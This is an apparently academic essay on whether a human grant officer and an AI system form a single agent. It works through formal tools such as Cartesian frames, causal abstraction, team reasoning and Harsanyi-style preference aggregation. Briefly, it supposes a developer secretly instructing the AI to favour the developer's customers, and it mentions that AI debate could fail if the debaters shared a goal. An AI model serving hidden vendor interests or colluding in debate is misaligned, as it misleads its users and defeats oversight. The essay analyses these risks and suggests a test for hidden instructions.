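The software company influenced the grants before the officer opened the program, because it trained the model and may have added standing instructions that she can't see. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models towards the character and values set out in its published constitution. If the AI system prefers well-documented applicants because the company taught it to value evidence, then the officer, the AI system and the company all contributed to the bus grant, and the candidate agent may consist of all three.

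But contributing to a result isn't enough to make someone a member. The officer's old schoolteachers also influenced the grant, and nobody would include them. *Cognition spaces* takes a broad view, describing xenobots, small living robots made from cells, as part of extended networks that include the experimenters and the AI tools that helped design them. By that standard, the grant pair would also include the company, its engineers, the charity's board, and probably the people who wrote the training text.

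A narrower standard would count the company as a member only if it responds to what the pair does in ways that help keep the pair on course. A company that sells the same system to everyone fails this standard. If the charity's grants went badly wrong, the company wouldn't notice, and its next update would come out on the same day with the same contents. The company is a powerful part of the pair's surroundings. A supplier that reviewed the charity's failed projects every month and adjusted the ranking to prevent more of them would be much closer to a third member.

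The company may also have aims that conflict with the charity's. Suppose it has given the AI system standing instructions to favour applicants who use the company's accounting software. If the officer notices the pattern and corrects for it, the instructions are an outside disturbance. If she doesn't, money will keep going to the company's customers, and a description that leaves out the company will predict the wrong grants. It would then be more accurate to say that the company is using the pair, or that the AI system is partly the company's delegate, than that three parties are pursuing a goal together. If the company allowed it, the charity could test for this influence by running the same applications with and without the standing instructions.

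### Millions of pairs and one model

Millions of other people may use the company's model on the same morning. If the trained model is the AI member of the pair, each of those people also forms a pair with it, and any of these pairs that form a single agent have the model as a shared part.

Two agents can share a member and still be separate. One person can sit on the boards of three companies, and the companies remain three agents. But a director who learns on Monday that a supplier is bankrupt will remember it at another company's meeting on Tuesday. A language model has no such memory of its own, so what the officer tells it about the bus operator doesn't reach the dentist. The two pairs therefore resemble boards with different directors who had the same education.

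If the AI member is a thread, the pairs don't overlap, though their threads may run on the same hardware at different times. If it is a character with saved memory, each user has a separate one. Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the view that a single mind consists of the mechanisms that produce a given character across all of a model's conversations. Then the officer and the dentist would be working with the same mind, though neither would learn from it what the other had said.

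None of this makes the millions of pairs one agent. A flaw in the model could bias grants towards large charities all over the country, and an update could reverse that bias overnight, but having the same cause wouldn't give the pairs a shared goal. For them to form one agent, something would have to compare the results across pairs and correct them. The company might do that by collecting usage data and retraining the model. In that case, the larger agent is most likely the company itself, with the users as a source of information.

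### Three formal ways to draw the boundary

Mathematical work offers more exact ways to mark off a system, though each requires different information and answers a different question.

In *Cartesian Frames* (2021), Scott Garrabrant, Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild describe an agent by what it could do. A frame has a set A of the agent's options, a set E of possible states of its environment, and a rule that assigns a possible world to each combination of an option and a state. In the small frame below, the officer's options are the rows. The AI system is part of her environment, so its options are the columns.

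| | AI system lists the theatre | AI system leaves it off |
|---|---|---|
| Officer funds the theatre if it is listed | theatre listed, theatre funded | theatre unlisted, bus funded |
| Officer funds the bus | theatre listed, bus funded | theatre unlisted, bus funded |

An agent can ensure an outcome if one of its options leads to that outcome whatever the environment does. The officer can't ensure that the theatre gets the money, because the AI system may leave it off the list. Swapping the table's rows and columns gives the AI system's frame. The AI system can't ensure a theatre grant either, because the officer may choose the bus.

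The tensor product combines the two frames into one for the team. The team has four options, one for each combination of an option for the officer and an option for the AI system. The team's environment consists of all the ways to treat each member as part of the other's environment so that both frames agree on what happens. Here there is only one such way, so the team can ensure a theatre grant by listing the theatre and funding it.

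The result depends on how much detail the possible worlds contain. If they include only who got the money, and not what was on the list, the definition allows a second environment, in which the bus gets the money whatever the members do, so the team can no longer ensure a theatre grant. Garrabrant has defined a restricted version of the product that can exclude such environments, but someone has to decide which ones to exclude.

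The input is a set of possible worlds and each member's options, and the output is the team's joint options and what they can ensure. That output doesn't show that the team wants anything, since two strangers who each hold one of the two keys needed to open a safe also have joint options.

In *The information theory of individuality* (2020), David Krakauer and colleagues propose that an individual is something that carries information from its own past into its own future. Their basic measure is the mutual information between a system's present state and its next one, I(Sₜ; Sₜ₊₁), which is how much knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second.

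Suppose the officer and the AI system each lean towards either rural or urban projects every month, and each copies the other's leaning from the month before. An observer studies many such pairs, with all four starting combinations equally common. The officer's leaning this month gives no information about her own leaning next month, so she scores 0 bits, and so does the AI system. The pair scores 2 bits, because their two leanings this month together determine both leanings next month. By this measure, the pair is an individual and neither member is.

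The pair could get a high score merely because its surroundings are stable. If the board issues guidelines that rarely change, and both members follow them exactly, this month's grants will predict next month's. Krakauer and colleagues therefore also use a version of the measure that takes the environment's state as known, I(Sₜ; Sₜ₊₁ | Eₜ). If the guidelines alone determine what the pair does next, this version equals zero.

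The measure needs a long record of states for the candidate system and its environment, and it gives a number for each possible boundary. The charity could compare the officer, the AI system, the pair, and the pair plus the developer. A high number isn't evidence of goals, however, because the current contents of a sealed archive, which has no goals, predict its future contents very well.

A group-level model in active inference does include something like goals. Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes an agent as modeling what causes its observations and acting to bring about the observations it prefers. The agent's boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that carries all the influence between inside and outside. For the pair, the blanket would include the applications and progress reports that come in and the grants and letters that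 go out.

*As One and Many* (2025), by Peter Waade and colleagues, applies this to groups. The researchers simulated a collective of agents choosing between gambles with unknown payoffs, treated the collective as one agent behind its own blanket, and estimated that agent's model from its behaviour. The group's model didn't follow in any simple way from its members' models. For the grant pair, an analyst would supply a boundary, a record of what crossed it and a family of possible models, and the procedure would return the beliefs, preferences and learning speed that fit best. It would also return a best fit for two strangers, so the analyst would still have to check whether the group-level model predicts new grants better than a description of the members does.

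### Arbitrary, or relative to a purpose?

All three methods require somebody to choose something before the calculation starts: the possible worlds, the states to record or the blanket. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that such a choice is unavoidable. They take an agent to be a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system has each of these features depends on a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

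Their argument about goals resembles the problem that some utility function can be found to fit any behavior. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees behaves as if it wanted the room at 20 degrees, so an observer needs another principle to decide which goals are meaningful. Adaptation raises a similar difficulty. If the AI system applies the same rule to every application, one observer may call it adaptive because different applications get different scores, while another may call it fixed because the rule never changes. They illustrate the boundary problem with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or the surroundings, depending on the activity.

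Abel and colleagues call these commitments arbitrary, but their argument shows only that an answer needs a frame, and that in many cases two plausible frames give different answers. It doesn't show that all frames are equally good, or that every case changes with the frame. Someone who wanted the officer and the AI system to be one agent might find a frame that made them one, but that frame could be worse than others. A pair that kept its goal through changes of officer and model would look like an agent in many reasonable frames, while a single exchange with a chatbot would look like one only in a rather contrived frame.

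Abel and colleagues mention that one could choose the frames that help to predict or explain, but they leave the formal version to later work. (One formal approach, causal abstraction, tests when a simpler model gives the same answers as a detailed one.) Which frame is useful depends on what someone wants to know. If the charity's board wants to know whether its grants will change when the officer retires, it should draw the boundary around the officer's role, the AI system and their record. If the software company wants to know what an update will do to all its customers, it should group together every pair that uses the model. If the officer wants to know whether the AI system still remembers a promise from this morning, she can draw the boundary around the conversation alone.

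These answers don't conflict, and each can turn out to be wrong. Suppose the board predicts that the grants will stay the same, but they change as soon as the officer leaves. Then the board drew the wrong boundary for its purpose or misjudged what was inside it. The choice of boundary would be arbitrary if the board counted the software company as part of the pair in years when the grants did well and left it out when they failed. The board can prevent this by deciding on the boundary, and what it expects the pair to do, before it looks at the results.

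Sometimes two frames serve the same purpose equally well. One analyst might treat the saved record as the AI system's memory, and another might treat it as something the pair owns jointly. If both analysts predict the same grants and the same response to every replacement, there may be no further fact about who is right. The board doesn't need to settle the question unless it has to decide who keeps the record when the charity changes supplier.

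## The prediction test: when a one-agent model fits the pair

After drawing a boundary around the officer and the AI system, the charity's board can check whether treating them as one agent predicts what they do. A single successful prediction is weak evidence, since Dennett's electrician could predict lightning by treating it as an agent. Researchers have therefore looked for stricter versions of the test, starting with single systems.

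### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A device description gives the output for each input, as in "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly chooses the actions that serve it best. The observer works out how probable each kind of description makes the behaviour. Suppose A is that probability averaged over the possible goals, D is the same average over the possible device rules, and the observer starts out undecided. Then:

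P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were over 900 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the device description was much more likely. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach. One that headed for the magenta balloon and then the green one counted as an agent only if the agent description allowed the goal to change.

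The charity could apply the formula to two hundred past grants. The agent description is that the pair wants the most benefit from applicants who finish what they start, and the device description is a ranking formula plus a list of reasons for rejecting applicants. But this comparison omits the most important rival, that the officer and the AI system are two agents with separate goals. The agent description might beat the device description only because the officer is an agent.

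The result also depends on the observer. Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective because it reflects what the observer already knows and assumes. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "start heating if it's too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

### Whether it would have acted differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies two problems with this approach. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already so short that mentioning a goal can't shorten it. The approach also looks only at what the system actually does, so it might count a rock as an agent if the rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, since the rock is then very good at reducing the flow of water.

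They propose instead to count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. The rock doesn't count, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. In their example of a system that does count, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares and can go left or right, but it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, so the mouse gets it 70 per cent of the time by going right and 30 per cent by going left. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns this, it will go left. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, it should aim away from the cheese.

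The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, so it isn't an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about reinforcement learning, which adjusts an AI system according to rewards. They say the training process is an agent, but the finished policy usually isn't, because it no longer adapts.

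Kenton and colleagues turned the definition into an experimental procedure for finding agents. The experimenter changes how one part of the system works, holds the rest fixed, and sees which decision rules change in response. To check whether a rule responds because of what its decisions bring about, the experimenter then cuts off those effects. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it went, the mouse would have no reason to adjust to the cheese. The procedure groups the decisions into agents according to the outcomes they respond to.

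The procedure can group two agents as one when they want the same thing. In an assistance game, a person and a robot have the same utility function, but the robot has to work out what the person wants from her actions. The procedure assigned all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake and hope to correct it in later work, but a person and a robot that want exactly the same thing might really be one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example that shows why shared values aren't enough to make two agents one.

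### Replacing two agents with one

Jørgensen and colleagues start from a causal game, a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what. In the grant case, the AI system's shortlist and the officer's strikes are decisions, and whether the project succeeds is partly chance. Each of these variables has a mechanism, the rule that determines its value. The officer's mechanism is her policy for striking out applicants. Changing that policy affects every grant she handles, whereas changing one strike by hand affects only that grant.

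A rationality relation specifies which policies would be rational for an agent with a given utility function in each set of circumstances. Jørgensen and colleagues most often use best response, which allows any policy that gives the highest expected utility when everything else is held fixed. The officer is an agent, relative to a utility function and a rationality relation, if her policy is always one that the relation allows. She is a non-trivial agent if she would also respond differently to the same information in at least two sets of circumstances. This excludes systems that never adjust, but it doesn't settle which utility function is right.

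Jørgensen and colleagues then ask when a simple model with one agent can replace a detailed model with several. Call the detailed model M and the simple one M\*. A translation τ converts outcomes in M into outcomes in M\*. For example, "the AI system ranked the bus service second and the officer struck out the first applicant" becomes "the pair funded the bus service". Another translation, ω, does the same for changes that someone makes to the mechanisms. In simplified notation, M\* is a valid abstraction of M if, for every change y that ω covers:

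τ(outcomes of M after y) = outcomes of M\* after ω(y)

Suppose the price of fuel doubles. An analyst could put the new price into the detailed model and work out how the AI system would rank the applicants, whom the officer would strike out, and who would get the grant. Or the analyst could put it into the simple model and work out whom a single agent would fund. For the simple model to fit, the two results must match, and they must also match when nothing changes. If a game has more than one solution, the two models must have the same set of possible results. An abstraction is strong if every change to the simple model also corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

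### Two programmes and one shared score

Suppose the charity will run one of two programmes itself. Programme 0 delivers library books and programme 1 drives people to hospital. The officer hires the staff and the AI system books the vehicles, and they choose at the same time without consulting each other. Both aim to make the programme do as well as possible, and they share the scores below, which come from an example by Jørgensen and colleagues.

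| | AI system picks 0 | AI system picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Officer picks 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Officer picks 1 | 0 | 2 |

If the AI system books library vans, the officer's best response is to hire librarians, because hiring drivers would score 0. If she hires librarians, its best response is to book library vans. Both picking programme 0 is therefore a solution, and so is both picking programme 1, which they would both prefer. A single agent that controlled both choices would always pick programme 1. The detailed model has two possible results and the simple model has one, so the equation fails. By this test the officer and the AI system aren't one agent, even though they have identical values and respond to each other perfectly.

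An observer might not notice the difference for years, because a pair that always picked programme 1 would look exactly like a single agent. But suppose the hospital starts its own transport service, so that programme 1 now scores only 0.5. A single agent would switch to the library books, but two best responders might keep driving people to hospital, because either one would score 0 by switching alone.

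Jørgensen and colleagues show that another kind of rationality changes the result. A first mover chooses as though the others will see its choice and then give their best response. The officer reasons that if she hires librarians, the AI system will book library vans and they will score 1, but if she hires drivers, it will book minibuses and they will score 2, so she hires drivers. The AI system reasons the same way and books minibuses. The only remaining solution is programme 1, and the one-agent model is now a strong abstraction of the detailed one. The officer's choice depends on what she believes about the AI system. If she thought it was a fixed program that always booked library vans, she would hire librarians.

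Each first mover expects the other to follow, but both lead. This does no harm when they share a score. If the officer preferred the hospital programme and the AI system preferred the library one, each would choose its own favourite and expect the other to follow, and they would end up with drivers for the hospital programme and vans for the library one.

The equation also doesn't cover a change to only one of the two choices, because the one-agent model treats them as a single decision. Suppose a fault makes the AI system book library vans whatever the scores are. A best-responding officer who knew this would hire librarians and rescue the programme. A first-moving officer who still believed that the AI system would follow her would hire drivers, and the programme would fail. So only the pair that fails the prediction test corrects the fault. A charity that wants to know whether the pair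 compensates for its members' errors has to test that separately.

### Asking what "we" should do

Game theorists call this kind of game Hi-Lo. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, report that the overwhelming majority of people who play it in experiments pick the better option. Standard game theory can't explain why they should pick it. If each player expects the other to pick the better option, it is rational to pick it, but the same is true of the worse option. The players can't work out which one to pick even if both are perfectly rational and know this about each other.

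Gold and Sugden think the difficulty comes from each player asking "What should I do?" In team reasoning, the players ask "What should we do?" Suppose each member of a group identifies with it, meaning that they think of the group as a single unit of agency pursuing one objective. If they all want to maximise the same score, and exactly one combination of actions does so, each member should do their part of that combination. A member can reason this way only if it is common knowledge that everyone identifies with the group, wants to maximise that score, and knows which combination is best. In the two-programme game, the officer and the AI system would both conclude that the best combination is programme 1 and do their parts.

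If the group has only one member, team reasoning becomes ordinary individual reasoning. Gold and Sugden use this to explain why the two kinds of reasoning can conflict even when both are valid. The two kinds rest on different premises about who the agent is, and nobody can reason as a separate agent and as part of a larger one at the same time.

First movers and team reasoners both choose programme 1, so the two-programme game can't distinguish them, but the Prisoner's Dilemma can. Suppose the charity scores the officer and the AI system separately, and each can either check applications thoroughly or skim them and rely on the other's work. The scores below, with the officer's first, follow a version of the game in Gold and Sugden's *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (2007).

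| | AI system checks | AI system skims |
|---|---|---|
| Officer checks | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Officer skims | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A best responder skims, because skimming scores higher whatever the other player does. A first mover also skims, because it expects the other player to skim whatever it does. Team reasoners who want the highest total would both check thoroughly, for a total of 6. When people play this game once for money, between 40 and 50 per cent typically cooperate, according to Gold and Sugden.

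This makes the second game a better test of an AI system. In Hi-Lo, a language model might pick programme 1 only because 2 is bigger than 1. Gold and Sugden note that most plausible theories of imperfect rationality also predict that players will choose the better option in that game. Thorough checking in the second game could still come from a fixed instruction to be careful. The charity could rule that out by changing the scores so that the total is highest when only the officer checks. A team reasoner would then leave the checking to her.

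Gold and Sugden also argue that an intention is collective because of the reasoning that produced it, which they think accounts such as Bratman's leave out. If two people each take too many fish because the other is doing so, their plans fit together, but they don't jointly intend to empty the sea. The prediction test can't always detect this difference. In the two-programme game, the same one-agent model fits two first movers and two team reasoners, although only the team reasoners think of themselves as a unit.

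### Different aims that combine into one

Shared values are neither sufficient nor necessary for a one-agent model to fit. In the actor-critic system, for example, the actor follows the ratings of a critic whose only goal is accuracy. The charity could organise its grants in the same way. Suppose two bus operators apply for money to take villagers to a clinic. The AI system forecasts the chance that each grant will get people to their appointments, and the charity judges the system only on its accuracy. The officer funds whichever operator has the higher forecast.

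The first operator has a 20 per cent chance of getting a licence to run on weekdays, and the second has a 70 per cent chance. Without the licence, an operator can run only at weekends. The clinic sees most patients on weekdays, so a villager who needs an appointment has a 90 per cent chance of getting to one by a weekday bus and a 10 per cent chance by a weekend bus. The forecasts are:

- First operator: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
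- Second operator: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The officer funds the second operator. Then the clinic moves most of its appointments to the weekend, which reverses the 90–10 split. The AI system, still trying to be accurate, now forecasts 0.74 for the first operator and 0.34 for the second, and the officer switches to the first. A single agent that wanted villagers to get to the clinic would have made the same two choices, but neither member has that aim. If the AI system's forecasts had stayed the same, the officer would have kept funding the second operator. An accurate forecast that nobody would get there would have met the AI system's aim just as well.

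Kenton and colleagues suggested that a model with one agent could describe the actor-critic system, and Jørgensen and colleagues proved that such a model is a strong abstraction in a version with two actions and two states. The result matters because analysing the parts separately can be misleading. Kenton and colleagues discuss a plausible-looking diagram in which only the critic is an agent. Someone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. Similarly, an auditor who interviewed the officer and examined the AI system might find nobody trying to get villagers to the clinic, and fail to predict that the money would move when the clinic changed its hours.

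The one-agent model gives the right answer when the clinic or the operators change, but it doesn't cover changes to the critic, because the critic isn't part of the model. If a software update made the AI system's forecasts favour large operators, the officer would follow those forecasts, and the pair would no longer act like an agent that wanted villagers to get to the clinic.

### When the parts never adjust

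Jørgensen and colleagues also prove (Proposition 16) that in some cases there is no non-trivial agent at the higher level. Suppose the AI system applies a fixed ranking formula and the officer strikes out applicants using a fixed checklist, and neither rule changes whatever happens to the buses, the clinic or the villages. Then the pair's combined decision isn't a non-trivial agent, provided that the simple model is a strong abstraction and keeps all the information the decision depends on.

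In the proof, any two sets of circumstances in the simple model each correspond to some change in the detailed model, because the abstraction is strong. The officer's and the AI system's rules are the same after both changes, so they respond to the same information in the same way. The simple model must match the detailed one, so the pair's response to that information is also the same in both sets of circumstances. A non-trivial agent's response would have to differ between at least two sets of circumstances.

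The condition about information prevents a misleading result. Suppose the simple model puts applicants with audited accounts and applicants with good references into one category, "reliable", but the officer's checklist always accepts the first kind and always rejects the second. If 80 per cent of the reliable applicants have audited accounts this year and 30 per cent do next year, the pair will seem to have become much harder on reliable applicants, even though only the mix of applicants has changed and the checklist is the same.

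The proposition holds in only one direction. The officer and the AI system can adjust without forming an agent, as the two best responders do. Whether the proposition applies also depends on how the analyst sets up the model. If the clinic's opening hours are an input to the ranking formula, a change in the hours changes the ranking but not the formula, so the mechanism still counts as fixed. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could help with AI debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. The method could fail if the debaters were pursuing a shared goal, and the proposition gives one set of conditions under which they couldn't share one.

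### A simulation with a thousand voters

Two models rarely match exactly outside simple examples, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely a model with fewer agents could approximate a larger one. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen benefits from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffers from the world's total. Each country's citizens vote on how much it should pollute. The researchers then lowered the amount of pollution some citizens wanted, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent.

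They compared three voting methods. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) method, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country picks the level with the highest total benefit to its citizens. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under random dictator, one citizen chosen at random decides. The baseline prediction was that nothing would change.

| Voting method | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline |
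|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Compared with the baseline, the country model reduced the error by 95 per cent for VCG and about 89 per cent for median voting, but increased it by about 9 per cent for random dictator. The population was the same each time, so how well a country resembled an agent depended on how it combined its citizens' votes.

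These results are less informative than they look. For VCG, the country model is exactly right by construction, because the citizens' utility functions add up to a function of the same form, so the only error comes from estimating the model. For random dictator, the outcome depends on which citizen is chosen, so any single prediction will often be wrong. The large error shows only that this model failed to capture stable goals, not that such a country has no goals.

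Median voting is the most interesting case, but the country model had a lot of freedom there. It predicts that a country's pollution will be

q = α/2 − δQ

where Q is the world's total, α reflects how much the country wants to pollute and δ how much it minds the total. A neural network learned how changes to the citizens' preferences should alter each country's α. But whatever levels the citizens produce, setting α = 2(q + δQ) for each country reproduces them exactly. The low error therefore shows that the network learned how votes respond to preferences. It would be better evidence that countries act as agents if each α could depend only on that country's own citizens, or if a network that predicted pollution directly had done worse.

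### An experiment for the officer and the AI system

The simulation tested voters, not people working with AI. To test a pair, researchers could ask officers to screen practice applications with an AI system, using made-up applicants whose chances of success the researchers control. Before the test, the researchers would write down which decisions belong to the pair, what score the pair is supposed to pursue, and how each planned change should appear in the one-agent model. Fixing this last translation, ω, in advance would prevent them from later choosing one that made the model fit.

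They would then change the circumstances several times, for example by making transport more expensive or small charities less likely to finish their projects. Each change would have to last long enough for the pair to notice and adapt. Some changes should be visible only to the AI system and others only to the officer. If the AI system learns that small charities now finish fewer projects, and the officer shifts grants to larger ones, the information has affected the pair's decision. If the grants don't shift, the members may have adapted separately without the pair adapting.

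The researchers would fit four models to the results of some of the changes and use each model to predict the results of the others. The models would treat the pair as a fixed procedure, an officer using a tool, two agents with separate utility functions, or one composite agent. AI systems can give different answers to the same request, so the researchers would need to repeat each condition and compare how often each grant occurs. The one-agent model would do well if it predicted the new results as accurately as the two-agent model did, while using fewer adjustable numbers.

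The researchers need to compare the pair with an officer using a tool, because a one-agent model also fits that case. If the officer alone sets the aims and the AI system carries them out faithfully, the single agent in the model is the officer. To distinguish this case from a joint agent, the researchers could give some officers a new private aim, or replace the AI system, and see whether the grants change in response to either. They could also include the two-programme game and lower the score for the programme that the pair had been choosing. A pair that stayed with the worse programme because neither member would switch alone would fit the two-agent model better.

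### Whether a good prediction is enough

Some philosophers would say that a pair could pass this experiment and still not be an agent, because too many things can be described in terms of beliefs and goals. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) gives formal support to this worry. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard model of an agent that has to act without seeing the full state of the world. The paper points out that even a machine with no outputs can be consistently interpreted as having an internal state that influences the world, though its "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

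The causal test is harder to satisfy. If the outcomes are grants that the charity has paid, a machine that can't affect them can't pass just because the analyst assigns it imaginary actions. The one-agent model must also predict what happens after changes, which it couldn't do for the rock in the pipe. But the test still depends on which changes the analyst includes. A pair might match the model when fuel prices rise but not when the AI system's forecasts become biased, and an analyst who wanted to find an agent could leave out the second change. The evidence is stronger when the model predicts correctly across more changes and the analyst has less freedom in translating them.

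This evidence would still not be conclusive for someone who agrees with List that an agent must actually have states that represent and motivate, and Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim that it would be. They treat the group as a black box, set aside accounts on which members must model each other's minds, and say that agency may involve more than rational, goal-driven behaviour. They also describe their voting example as a proof of concept that favours simplicity over realism, and say that a theory predicting when collective agency will emerge has yet to be developed.

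Their models also describe what happens once everyone's policies have settled, but the officer and the AI system may never reach that point. Suppose she sees too many large charities on the shortlist and starts striking them out. The AI system learns from this and sends more small ones, and she then strikes out the small ones that look risky. If they keep adjusting to each other, the grants could swing between large and small charities for months, and a model of settled policies wouldn't predict which applicant gets the money in any given month.

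## Combining two sets of beliefs and preferences into one

A one-agent model needs one set of beliefs and one utility function. So far the analyst has proposed them and checked the predictions, but one could also try to build them from what the officer and the AI system each believe and want. The discursive dilemma showed how hard it is to combine yes-or-no judgments. Probabilities and utilities carry more information, which is enough to solve the problem if the members agree about the probabilities, but the problem returns in another form if they disagree.

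### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups that meet three conditions:

- Each member maximises expected utility.
- The group also maximises expected utility, and everyone uses the same probabilities.
- If all the members are indifferent between two options, so is the group.

The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference to its choices. For the officer (O) and the AI system (A):

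U = w_O × u_O + w_A × u_A

If the group must also prefer an option whenever one member prefers it and no member prefers the alternative, both weights are positive.

A coin toss shows why the utilities have to add up in this way. Suppose the officer scores the theatre 10 and the tutoring programme 0, while the AI system scores them 0 and 100. A coin toss between the two is worth 5 to her and 50 to the AI system. If some other project is worth exactly 5 and 50 for certain, both members are indifferent between it and the coin toss, so the pair must be too. The pair's score for the coin toss is halfway between its scores for the theatre and the tutoring programme, so its score for the certain project must also be halfway. The theorem therefore rules out a concern for fairness that would make the pair prefer the certain project because the coin toss always disappoints one member.

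### Comparing the officer's scale with the AI system's

The theorem proves that weights exist but doesn't give their values, which depend partly on the units of the scores. Multiplying all the AI system's scores by ten changes none of its choices, but its weight must then fall to a tenth of its previous value for the pair's choices to stay the same. The table adds a score for the bus service and shows what happens if the charity gives the members equal weights, first with the original scores and then with each member's scores rescaled to a range from 0 to 1.

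| | Officer | AI system | Total of the scores | Total on 0–1 scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Bus service | 6 | 70 | 76 | 1.3 |
| Tutoring | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |

The pair funds the tutoring programme under the first method and the bus service under the second. Giving everyone a range from 0 to 1 makes the result depend on which options are on the list, even though it looks fair. Suppose a fireworks display is added, and the officer likes it as little as the tutoring programme, while the AI system scores it at −900. After rescaling, the AI system's scores for the original three options all lie between 0.9 and 1. The theatre now wins with a total of 1.9, although neither member has changed its mind about those three.

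With two people, we have at least some evidence about whose preference is stronger. Harsanyi thought that we compare people's satisfactions by imagining ourselves in their position with their tastes, and that we can do this because human minds work in broadly similar ways. We can also see what people give up for the things they want. An officer who gives up her weekend to visit the theatre's rehearsals probably cares a good deal about the theatre.

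Neither kind of evidence works well for an AI system. Nobody knows whether being in its position feels like anything, and it has no free time to give up. It may say that it cares "very strongly" about the tutoring programme, but its training and instructions affect how strongly it expresses itself. Its developer could multiply every number in its objective by a thousand without changing what it does. The company could also run ten copies of it, and it isn't obvious whether ten identical preferences should count ten times.

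How serious this is depends on what the weights are for. To describe what the pair values, an observer needs to know only how much each member actually influences its choices, and might estimate this from past grants. Someone who thinks an AI system has no welfare could still find that its scores have a large weight in the pair. The scales must be compared if someone asks what weights the pair ought to have because each member's satisfaction matters. The charity's board can avoid that question by setting the weights as a policy, for example by deciding how much measurable benefit it would give up for a project that the officer strongly favours. The weights then express the board's values and do not measure whether the officer or the AI system would be more disappointed.

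### When the members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem requires everyone to use the same probabilities, but the officer and the AI system often have different information. Suppose builders are repairing the village hall, and the charity is considering a pledge to give the grant to the theatre if the hall opens by spring (event E) and to the tutoring programme if it doesn't. Without the pledge, the money goes to the bus service, which both members score at 0 on a new scale. The officer scores the theatre +1 and the tutoring programme −1, while the AI system scores the theatre −1 and the tutoring programme +1.

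The officer has talked to the builders and gives E a probability of 0.9. The AI system has seen how late such repairs usually run and gives it 0.1. Their expected scores for the pledge are:

- Officer: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8
- AI system: 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8

Both members want the pledge. But if the pair weights them equally, its score is 0 whether or not the hall opens, so it is indifferent to the pledge whatever probability it gives to E. If signing lowered each member's score by 0.01, each would still expect 0.79, but the pair would expect −0.02 and refuse.

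In 1989 Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish showed that the problem isn't limited to equal weights. Their theorem concerns two Bayesian decision makers, meaning agents who assign probabilities to events and maximise expected utility. The two disagree about the probability of at least one event, and their utility functions differ by more than a change of scale. They agree that at least one outcome is better than another, and how much they value an outcome doesn't depend on which events occur. If the composite is also a Bayesian decision maker of this kind, and strictly prefers one option to another whenever both members do, then its preferences must be exactly the officer's or exactly the AI system's.

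The reason is easiest to see when only one member cares about certain differences. Suppose the officer prefers a rural choir to an urban one, while the AI system rates them equally. The pair might fund the rural choir if the hall opens and the urban one if it doesn't. Since only the officer cares which choir gets the money, the pair's score for this plan has to rise and fall with hers, so the pair must use her probability for E, 0.9. Now take two reading schemes that she rates equally but the AI system doesn't. By the same reasoning, the pair must use the AI system's probability, 0.1. The pair can't use both probabilities, so one member's weight has to be zero. The general proof doesn't require such pairs of projects, because combining several comparisons has the same effect.

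Philippe Mongin generalised the result in 1995 to groups of any size and to several versions of the unanimity condition. He assumed that no member's utility function can be made by adding together multiples (positive or negative) of the others' and a constant. Every member with any weight must then have the same probabilities as the group, so if no two members have the same probabilities, only one can have any weight. If instead no member's probabilities can be made from the others' in this way, every member with any weight must have either the same aims as the group or exactly opposite ones.

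This leaves few ways to give weight to both the officer and the AI system. They could have the same beliefs, as Harsanyi assumed. They could have the same aims, in which case the pair can use a weighted average of their probabilities. Or their aims could be exact opposites, as they are in the simplified scores for the pledge. If the officer's weight were 19 times the AI system's, the pair could have her aims and a probability of about 0.94 for E, which is higher than either member's. The pair would then want the pledge. But this doesn't work if there is an outcome that both dislike, such as someone stealing the money.

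Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish found in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991) that even when the value of an outcome can depend on events, a compromise between two Bayesian agents exists only under very restrictive conditions. A theatre grant, for example, is probably worth more if there is a hall to perform in.

### Whether both members' consent should count

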